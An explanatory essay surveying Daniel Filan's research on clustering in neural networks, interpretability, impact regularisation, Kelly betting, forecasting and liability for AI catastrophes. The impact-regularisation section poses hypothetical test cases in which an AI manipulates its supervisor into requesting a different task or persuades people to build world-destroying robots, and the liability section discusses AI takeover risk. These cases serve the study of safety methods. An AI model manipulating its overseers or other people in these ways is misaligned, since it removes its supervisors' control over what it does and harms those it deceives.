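Clusters seem to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn, and after pruning none of them was more clusterable than its shuffles. With only 3,000 such images, the networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. The arrangement of the surviving weights also matters, since the representative networks in a further test were still more clusterable than versions with the same connections but shuffled strengths.

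The researchers suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task in which separate groups of neurons can process each half of the image. All ten pruned MLPs trained on this task or a version with pictures of clothing were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, compared with seven of ten when both halves showed the same class. Another test gave evidence against the related idea that groups specialise in types of input. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone.

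Two choices in the method affect how far to trust these numbers. The results were similar for 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with two groups none of the 40 networks tested was significantly clusterable. When an L2 penalty left a few neurons almost disconnected from the rest, producing an n-cut near zero, the researchers retrained the network until this stopped. Retraining was sensible because the score no longer described most of the network, but the need for it shows that a low n-cut can be misleading.

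### The cost of training for clusterability

The same paper tried to produce clusters deliberately. One method adds a penalty on the small eigenvalues of L to the training objective, because a graph with lower eigenvalues is easier to divide. Computing eigenvalues repeatedly was slow, partly because of a coding problem that the team noticed too late. They therefore tested the penalty only on small MLPs that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

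In pruned networks, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the number of networks that beat all their shuffles from four of ten to seven. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the share of digits the networks got wrong rose by more than half, though the paper describes this as little loss. Without pruning, accuracy barely changed, but only one of the ten networks with the penalty beat its shuffles.

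Another method takes less compute because it acts only once, before training. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplies the weights between neurons by 4.6 if their tags match and by 0.6 if they differ. In pruned MLPs trained on digits, this lowered the n-cut to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of the networks, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. The method worked much less well on convolutional networks. Since the tags are random, a low n-cut in these networks may reflect the starting weights more than how the task naturally divides.

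### Whether the clusters do anything

A group of neurons can be well connected internally without performing a task a person would recognise. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) stress that modularity in graph theory differs from the modularity engineers want, where each part has a function. They group neurons by similarity, without using the weights between them.

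The 2020 paper began to study what groups of neurons do by disabling them in a single clothing classifier. Some groups mattered more than any of 100 random sets of the same size, but by its own account the paper offered "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules. Hod, Filan and colleagues ran a fuller test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a preprint related to the 2022 workshop paper *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They examined whether clusters are "locally specialised", meaning that each performs an understandable part of the overall task.

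Since asking people to judge every cluster would take too long, the preprint uses two stand-ins. A cluster is important if disabling it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features. The researchers split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They then combined the rankings into one number,

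F = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where n is the number of pieces and pᵢ is how far down the ranking piece i came, as a fraction. Chance gives about 0.98, and a higher F means that unusually many pieces came near the top.

When the clusters came from the weights of the whole network, F for importance was 2.13 in the digit MLPs and 2.54 in VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks. It was 1.50 in the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, although the average piece in those networks was less important than the average random set. Clustering had found a few very important groups and many less important ones.

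To measure coherence, the researchers generated an image that excited all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, they probably respond to related features. By this measure, the pieces were usually more coherent than random sets of neurons. But they weren't specialized for particular classes. Disabling a piece did not tend to hurt recognition of some classes much more than others, and the damage was often more even than from disabling random neurons.

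The most useful result for checking a network before deployment is that clusters found from weights alone did about as well overall as clusters found from which neurons were active together. Exceptions included the CIFAR-10 networks, where the clusters from activity were clearly more coherent. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to screen for groups worth a closer look. It doesn't identify what a group does or how groups work together, both of which a developer would need to know to reconstruct an algorithm.

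### The dissertation

Filan (2024) brought the two lines of work together in his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*. He argued for treating a network as a computer program with many steps, and for looking for modules because they might be its subroutines. The more common approach treats neurons, or combinations of them, as representing features that people can name.

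For a new chapter, Filan worked with Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave to test the common approach on networks that predict the reward in CoinRun, a game in which the player must reach a coin. The networks predicted well on ordinary test data, but they also predicted high rewards for random noise, and one predicted a reward of 724 for an image designed to excite it. The researchers tried to fix this by training a network on such images with the correct reward of zero. That network predicted an average reward of 8.9 for a set of real examples, but only 4.6 when the player and coin moved to the left, and 0.03 when the player was jumping up to the coin.

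The researchers also tried to read the distance between player and coin from each layer's activity with a simple linear formula. In one network, always guessing the average gave an error of 17.2. Using the second layer reduced this to 11.6, but using the fourth gave 17.1, hardly better than guessing. Filan worried that the network might be storing some unusual function of the distance, so he built a simpler task with coloured dots where the distances the network needed were obvious. The formula did better there, but its error was still about half that of guessing the average. He concluded that the tools had exposed failures without explaining what the networks were computing.

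Filan wrote in his dissertation that the clusters play some functional role but that "it is as yet unclear what exactly that role is". He had tested only image classifiers. Large language models are transformers, whose attention layers move information between words, and he didn't know how to turn those layers into a sensible graph. He also doubted that single neurons were the right nodes, and suggested using combinations of them, such as the features that sparse autoencoders find.

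### Networks built to come apart

Other researchers have put more effort into training networks to be modular. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) give each neuron a position in space and penalize long connections, as in a brain. Ordinary training doesn't keep cooperating neurons together, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't affect the network's output. Their method produced visible modules on many simple tasks, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning.

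*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) seemed to contradict Filan more directly. The researchers found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and added a training penalty to separate them into clusters. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations were wrong and the techniques hadn't scaled well. They directed readers to corrected results in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which thanks Filan for discussions and still describes the clusters in pretrained models as highly enmeshed.

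The 2025 paper measures clusterability as the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. In the four-neuron example, that share is 2/2.01, or 99.5%. In Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, two clusters held 60% of the squared weight, compared with 50% expected by chance. Four clusters held 24%, compared with 25% expected by chance. After two rounds of further training with the penalty, four clusters held 97%.

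Much of the apparent conflict with Filan's results comes from the use of different measures. A network can be more clusterable than all its shuffled versions and still have strong connections between clusters, as the 70% figure for the pruned digit networks shows. Filan and colleagues asked whether training leaves more structure than chance would, while Golechha's team wanted clusters separate enough to study alone. The two teams also studied different networks. Filan's clearest results came from image classifiers trained with dropout and pruning, and he tested no language models. The Pythia result is a reason to doubt that his findings apply to language models, but settling the question would require applying both measures to the same models.

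Golechha's team also tested whether separation made their networks easier to study. On CIFAR-10, the parts of an ordinary network responsible for recognising each class had on average 61% more weights than those of a modular one. In a language model, about 30% of samples needed more than one module in the ordinary version, compared with about 1% in the modular one. The team reports no loss of overall performance on the tasks it tried. However, these were small models, and the earlier method had trouble scaling, so the results may not hold for large ones.

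### Language models in 2026

Filan's doubt about using neurons as nodes now has some support. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for separate parts of a language model's activity that handle syntax and meaning. One version of the search assigns each neuron entirely to one part. The others first mix the neurons' activity, using either a rotation or a more general reversible transformation. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the main score for one part was 0.33 with whole neurons, 0.85 after rotation and 0.94 after the general transformation. The other part scored 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66.

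A graph with one node per neuron could therefore miss real divisions. This doesn't refute Cammarata's view that most individual neurons are understandable, because neurons with clear meanings may still not form separate groups. It also doesn't support the n-cut, because the n-cut measures connections between neurons, while these scores concern what the model's activity represents.

*CORTEX* (2026) trains language models to form modules, some shared and some specialised by subject, without changing the models' architecture. It assigns groups of weights to modules according to how training on each subject would adjust them. This is closer to Hod's question about function than to the n-cut, because modules that specialise in different subjects could still be strongly connected. The models also got better at predicting text, whereas Filan's penalty made his pruned digit classifiers less accurate.

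## Decisions, shared beliefs and incentives

Reading a network's algorithm is one way to catch a system with a bad objective. Impact regularisation, one of the alternatives Rohin Shah listed, discourages an AI from making unnecessary changes to the world, which would limit the damage even if nobody found the fault. Victoria Krakovna, who works on these methods, told Filan on AXRP (2021) that such a general rule may be easier to specify than human values. With the rule in place, an AI told to make paperclips wouldn't turn the Earth into paperclips, though it might still not do quite what people wanted.

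### Tests for a low-impact AI

In *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, an Alignment Forum post, Filan collected 14 situations for testing such methods, most of them from other people's papers and conversations. He wanted to keep attention on how a system should behave, because he found it too tempting to look for the most beautiful principle. He had used similar cases to challenge definitions of optimisation.

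In the basic case, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Many methods give it a score such as

score = task reward − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much impact counts. Suppose the straight path earns 10, the detour earns 9, and breaking the vase is an impact of 1. With λ at 2, the straight path scores only 8, so the robot goes around. But λ can also be too high. In another case the system must grind wheat to make bread, and nobody can ungrind wheat. If the bread earns 10 and the grinding is an impact of 3, any λ above 3.3 makes doing nothing the better choice.

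Deciding what to compare the world with is harder. One candidate is the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. In Filan's test case for this baseline, the system has to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. After rescuing the vase, the system could put it back and let it smash, which would bring the world closer to the baseline. A penalty on every departure from the baseline would encourage this mistake, though Filan knew of no published method that made it.

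A "stepwise inaction" baseline avoids the problem by comparing the system's action at each moment with what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Once the vase has been rescued, it is safe by default, so putting it back counts as an impact. Adam Gleave suggested a case that shows the drawback. A system has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start operating, but hasn't finished the safety features. If it stops work, the plant will release radiation. Adding the safety features would change that future a great deal, so the stepwise baseline penalises the system for preventing a disaster it would otherwise have caused.

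Two more cases involve manipulating people. In the first, an AI receives one task a day. One evening it concludes that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic the next day, such as a new ice age. It could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table instead. In the second, releasing tiny robots that eat the world would best achieve the AI's objective, though making a tasty sandwich would be nearly as good. The AI can make the sandwich, release the robots, or talk people into building robots that do the same thing.

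A penalty on everything people do as a result of the AI's actions removes the AI's reason to talk them into building robots, but gives it a reason to interfere with a supervisor who is about to ask for an ice age. A penalty that ignores what people do removes the reason to interfere, but lets the AI cause any amount of harm by persuading someone else to do it. Filan took this argument from Alex Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. He noted that methods sometimes escape the dilemma, since all the published ones he knew of would just make the sandwich. He believed they all failed the supervisor case in their default form, perhaps because the supervisor's request would change what the AI itself did.

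A reader asked whether methods with a stepwise inaction baseline would pass. Filan first said no, because in the baseline the supervisor asks for an ice age and an inactive AI ignores the request, so carrying it out would count as a large impact. He then decided this answer was wrong, because such methods often compare doing nothing at all with taking one action now and doing nothing afterwards. The AI ignores the next day's request in both futures, so manipulating the supervisor tonight doesn't spare it a penalty. That weakens his claim that every published method fails, although the same baseline gives the wrong answer in the power plant example.

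People disagree about the right answer in some cases. In one, an AI is making breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. Charlie will vote for Alice after eating apricots and for Bob after eating biscuits, and prefers the biscuits. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein thought the AI should make the biscuits, since many minor effects could swing such a close election. Filan was less sure, because an AI free to tip many close decisions could have a lot of influence over the world. He was also unsure whether an AI should manipulate its supervisor. He thought this was almost certainly wrong if the supervisor was a trusted operator, but others had argued for it if a company sold the system to many people who couldn't all be trusted with large changes.

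A later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some types of side effect but said important challenges remained.

In a short note, Filan proposed another use for impact measures. Researchers want to study systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, but competence is hard to measure without knowing the goal. He suggested measuring how much a system changes other agents' ability to get what they want, and calling the system "consequential" if the change is large. The measure would still need a list of goals those agents might have, but he expected a roughly correct list to be enough, as long as nobody trained a system to optimise the measure.

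### Agreement and evidence

Filan's notes on rationality often concern people who want the same thing but have different information. In one note, two people have each secretly flipped a coin and want to know whether the coins match. Each person thinks the chance of a match is 50% whether their own coin shows heads or tails, so saying "50%" reveals nothing about that coin. They agree immediately and could repeat their probabilities forever without learning whether the coins match, although telling each other how the coins landed would settle it.

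Filan presented this as a caution about a result related to Aumann's agreement theorem. The theorem, by the game theorist Robert Aumann, concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. In the related result, two such people will converge if they take turns stating their probabilities. Neither result guarantees that they will end up believing what they would if they pooled their evidence, so it is better to describe the evidence.

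Filan also wrote about a paper by Aumann on what players must know about one another to be in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. With two players, it is enough for both to know each other's payoffs, rationality and expectations. With three, the conditions include shared initial beliefs and common knowledge of what everyone expects. Filan found this "pretty mysterious" until he worked through the proof. A Nash equilibrium treats players' choices as independent, but a player with two opponents might expect them to act in step, for instance by both going left or both going right. The extra conditions rule out such expectations.

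### Kelly betting

People who disagree can also bet. *Kelly Bet or Update?* contrasts two popular ideas on LessWrong, that beliefs should spread among honest, rational people and that a probability is a willingness to bet. Filan had already explored betting in *Kelly bettors*. It is the sixth post traceable to the blog, because GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it with a link to danielfilan.com. It is also the oldest of the six, since Filan wrote it about two years before it appeared on LessWrong in November 2018.

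The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a contract costs q and pays 1 if some event happens, and a bettor thinks the event has a probability p that is higher than q. The rule is to spend this fraction of one's money on the contract:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and can buy the contract for 0.7 should spend a third of their money. Filan derived the rule by maximising the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth after the bet,

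p log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

leaving out a constant for starting wealth. On a logarithmic scale, going from 50 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200, and losing everything is infinitely bad. The bettor therefore never stakes everything on an uncertain event.

Filan then considered a market made up of such bettors. He showed that each of them can divide all their money between the possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, whatever the prices. This is the same as betting a little and saving the rest, because equal numbers of contracts on every outcome are as good as cash. For example, if two bettors have 50 each, and one thinks an event is 80% likely and the other 60%, the first can put 40 on the event and 10 against it, and the second can put 30 on it and 20 against it.

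| Bettor's probability | Money on the event | Money against it | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 57.1 | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 42.9 | 66.7 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

Since 70 of the 100 is on the event, each contract on it costs 0.7. The first bettor buys 57.1 contracts with 40, and the second buys 42.9 with 30.

Now imagine one person who can't decide between two hypotheses, one giving the event a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. If she thinks them equally likely, her overall probability for the event is 0.7, the same as the market price. If the event happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, raises her confidence in the first hypothesis to

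0.5 × 0.8/0.7 = 57.1%.

That is the first bettor's share of the money. If the bettors bet on another event of the same kind without changing their beliefs, the price will still move to 0.714, which is also her new prediction.

The equivalence assumes that the bettors maximise expected log wealth, ignore their own effect on prices, and don't think the others know anything they don't. Without this last assumption, an offer to bet would be evidence, and the bettors might not trade at all. Filan extended the result to cases with infinitely many outcomes, such as where a dart lands on a board. In that example, people who bet on the exact spot but learn only the score end up with the same money as if they had bet on the score. He called the post "poorly written" and its algebra needlessly general, and admitted that part of the most general proof was sketchy.

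People disagree about whether someone who doesn't value money logarithmically has any reason to follow the Kelly rule. SimonM argued in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that the rule is about repeated bets. A reply, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argued that nearly every case for the rule assumes logarithmic utility somewhere. Filan had given both justifications, but he also saw why repetition wouldn't persuade someone who cares only about average wealth. If the first bettor could make the same bet at 0.7 ten times, was right about the odds and staked everything each time, he would have an 89% chance of ending up with nothing, but his average result would be about 190, compared with about 80 under the Kelly rule. Repetition makes ruin likely, but whether the small chance of a fortune is worth that risk still depends on the bettor's attitude to money.

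*Kelly bettors* is therefore a theorem about people with a particular attitude to money, and Filan doesn't develop it into a general theory of how to decide. He also used decision theory in a forum note that asked how to verify that two online identities belong to different people. He suggested having them play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. If the players follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, two strangers will betray each other, while one person behind both identities will cooperate. The test fails if that person would give up the gains from cooperating to keep the secret. Filan assumed causal decision theory here without defending it.

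### Models and forecasts

Filan prefers to decide whether something is worth doing by modelling the relevant part of the world and working out the consequences, rather than by listing considerations for and against it. A list often contains things that might happen, without estimates of how likely or important they are. Building a model requires estimating both, and can reveal consequences that nobody had thought of. He concedes that listing is much easier and that model builders also have to judge what to include. His own note is a list of considerations, and he leaves modelling the question to readers as "homework".

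During the COVID-19 pandemic, Filan built a model to estimate how much harm a healthy-seeming person would do to strangers by visiting family in the United States for Christmas. He multiplied the visitor's chance of being infected by the chance of infecting each relative. He then assumed that each infected person would infect one other three and a half days later, until vaccines became widely available in about eight months, for a chain of 70 people. At a death rate of 0.5% and 13 years of life lost per death, the people in the chain would lose 4.55 years of life, which he doubled to include lasting illness. For a careful visitor with four relatives, the expected loss was about two-thirds of a day of healthy life.

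A comment by Paul Christiano later convinced Filan that he had been thinking about the problem wrongly. Each infection led to about one more because people became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell. Part of the harm from an extra infection would therefore be that other people had less freedom to socialise, and he didn't know how to estimate that harm. The episode supports his case for models, because the mistake was in an explicit assumption that someone else could find, but it also shows that a precise answer can rest on a bad assumption.

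Forecasters are usually advised to replace vague questions, such as "Will I be single next Valentine's Day?", with ones that have clear answers. Filan agreed, but warned that the precise version may miss what the forecaster cared about. He repeated a story, which he hadn't verified, that a prediction market on whether Obamacare would become law resolved to "no" because of how it had defined Obamacare. He advised writing several precise versions of the question that would go wrong for different reasons. This takes more work and may spread prediction-market traders across several small, unreliable markets.

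Filan also used a script to check the accuracy of real prediction markets about Ukraine on the site Manifold. The average price over a market's life was about as accurate as a forecaster who is 80% sure each time and right 80% of the time. The price at the midpoint was only as accurate as a forecaster who is 72% sure and right 72% of the time. The average includes prices from near the end, when the answer may be almost known, so the midpoint is probably the fairer test. Filan added that judging either figure would require knowing how hard the questions were.

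Paying people for accurate forecasts can also give them a reason to influence the outcome. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win can earn more by campaigning for that candidate. Filan's deliberately strange solution was to save a copy of the forecaster's brain just after the prediction, then wake the copy after the election and reward or punish it. This assumes that the forecaster regards future copies of herself as herself, but regards a copy as someone else once it exists. She will then want to predict well, but will have no reason to influence the vote for the copy's sake. A commenter didn't share this view of personal identity. Filan was sympathetic, but said the assumption "buys you a neat result".

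### Liability for near-catastrophes

Filan's outline *Why I like AI doom liability* proposes a way to give AI companies a reason to avoid catastrophes. People harmed by a company can usually sue, which gives the company a reason to take care. But nobody could collect damages after an AI takeover. Filan would let people sue over smaller disasters and add punitive damages based on how close the company came to causing a takeover. Filan credits Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) and Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

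Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If the project also has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller disaster first, a court could add $100 billion to the damages for that disaster. The company's expected payment for the risk of catastrophe would then be $10 billion, due before any catastrophe happened, which would give it a reason to make the project safer.

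Filan liked that courts would act later than regulators, when people knew more about the risks. Juries would hear lawyers from both sides, and companies, which know the most about their own systems, would have to work out how to make them safe. He thought the policy would work whether AI is very dangerous or fairly harmless, as long as smaller disasters came before any AI takeover. He considered that plausible because he expected AI to advance gradually. If a takeover were the first serious failure, the policy could work only through companies' fear of being sued over smaller disasters that hadn't happened.

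Juries would also have to judge how close a disaster had come to a catastrophe. Filan saw a choice between a theoretically ideal formula, which would give juries a lot of discretion, and a cruder one that companies could predict more easily. He suggested allowing suits only over sufficiently large disasters, to discourage frivolous claims.

Ben Millwood, a commenter, pointed out that a company can't pay more than it has. If a gamble is equally likely to triple a company's value or bankrupt it, shareholders gain on average, however large the unpaid damages are. Filan replied that the law could require companies to carry hundreds of billions of dollars of insurance, and that insurers would charge more for reckless behaviour. This would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened and be able to pay for it if it did.

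Filan had no principled answer to the problem of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models greatly benefit users and safety researchers, but their developers don't collect most of those benefits. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, releasing the largest ones would probably stop making economic sense. Filan wasn't sure whether that would be good or bad.

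The policy also wouldn't work on AI that a government built. When a reader suggested making governments liable too, Filan answered that in the United States people can generally sue the government only with its consent. The proposal also relies on developers wanting a profit, which governments probably don't. By making private development more expensive, it might encourage governments to build the most powerful systems themselves.

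California's main 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not provide for damages based on how close an incident came to catastrophe.
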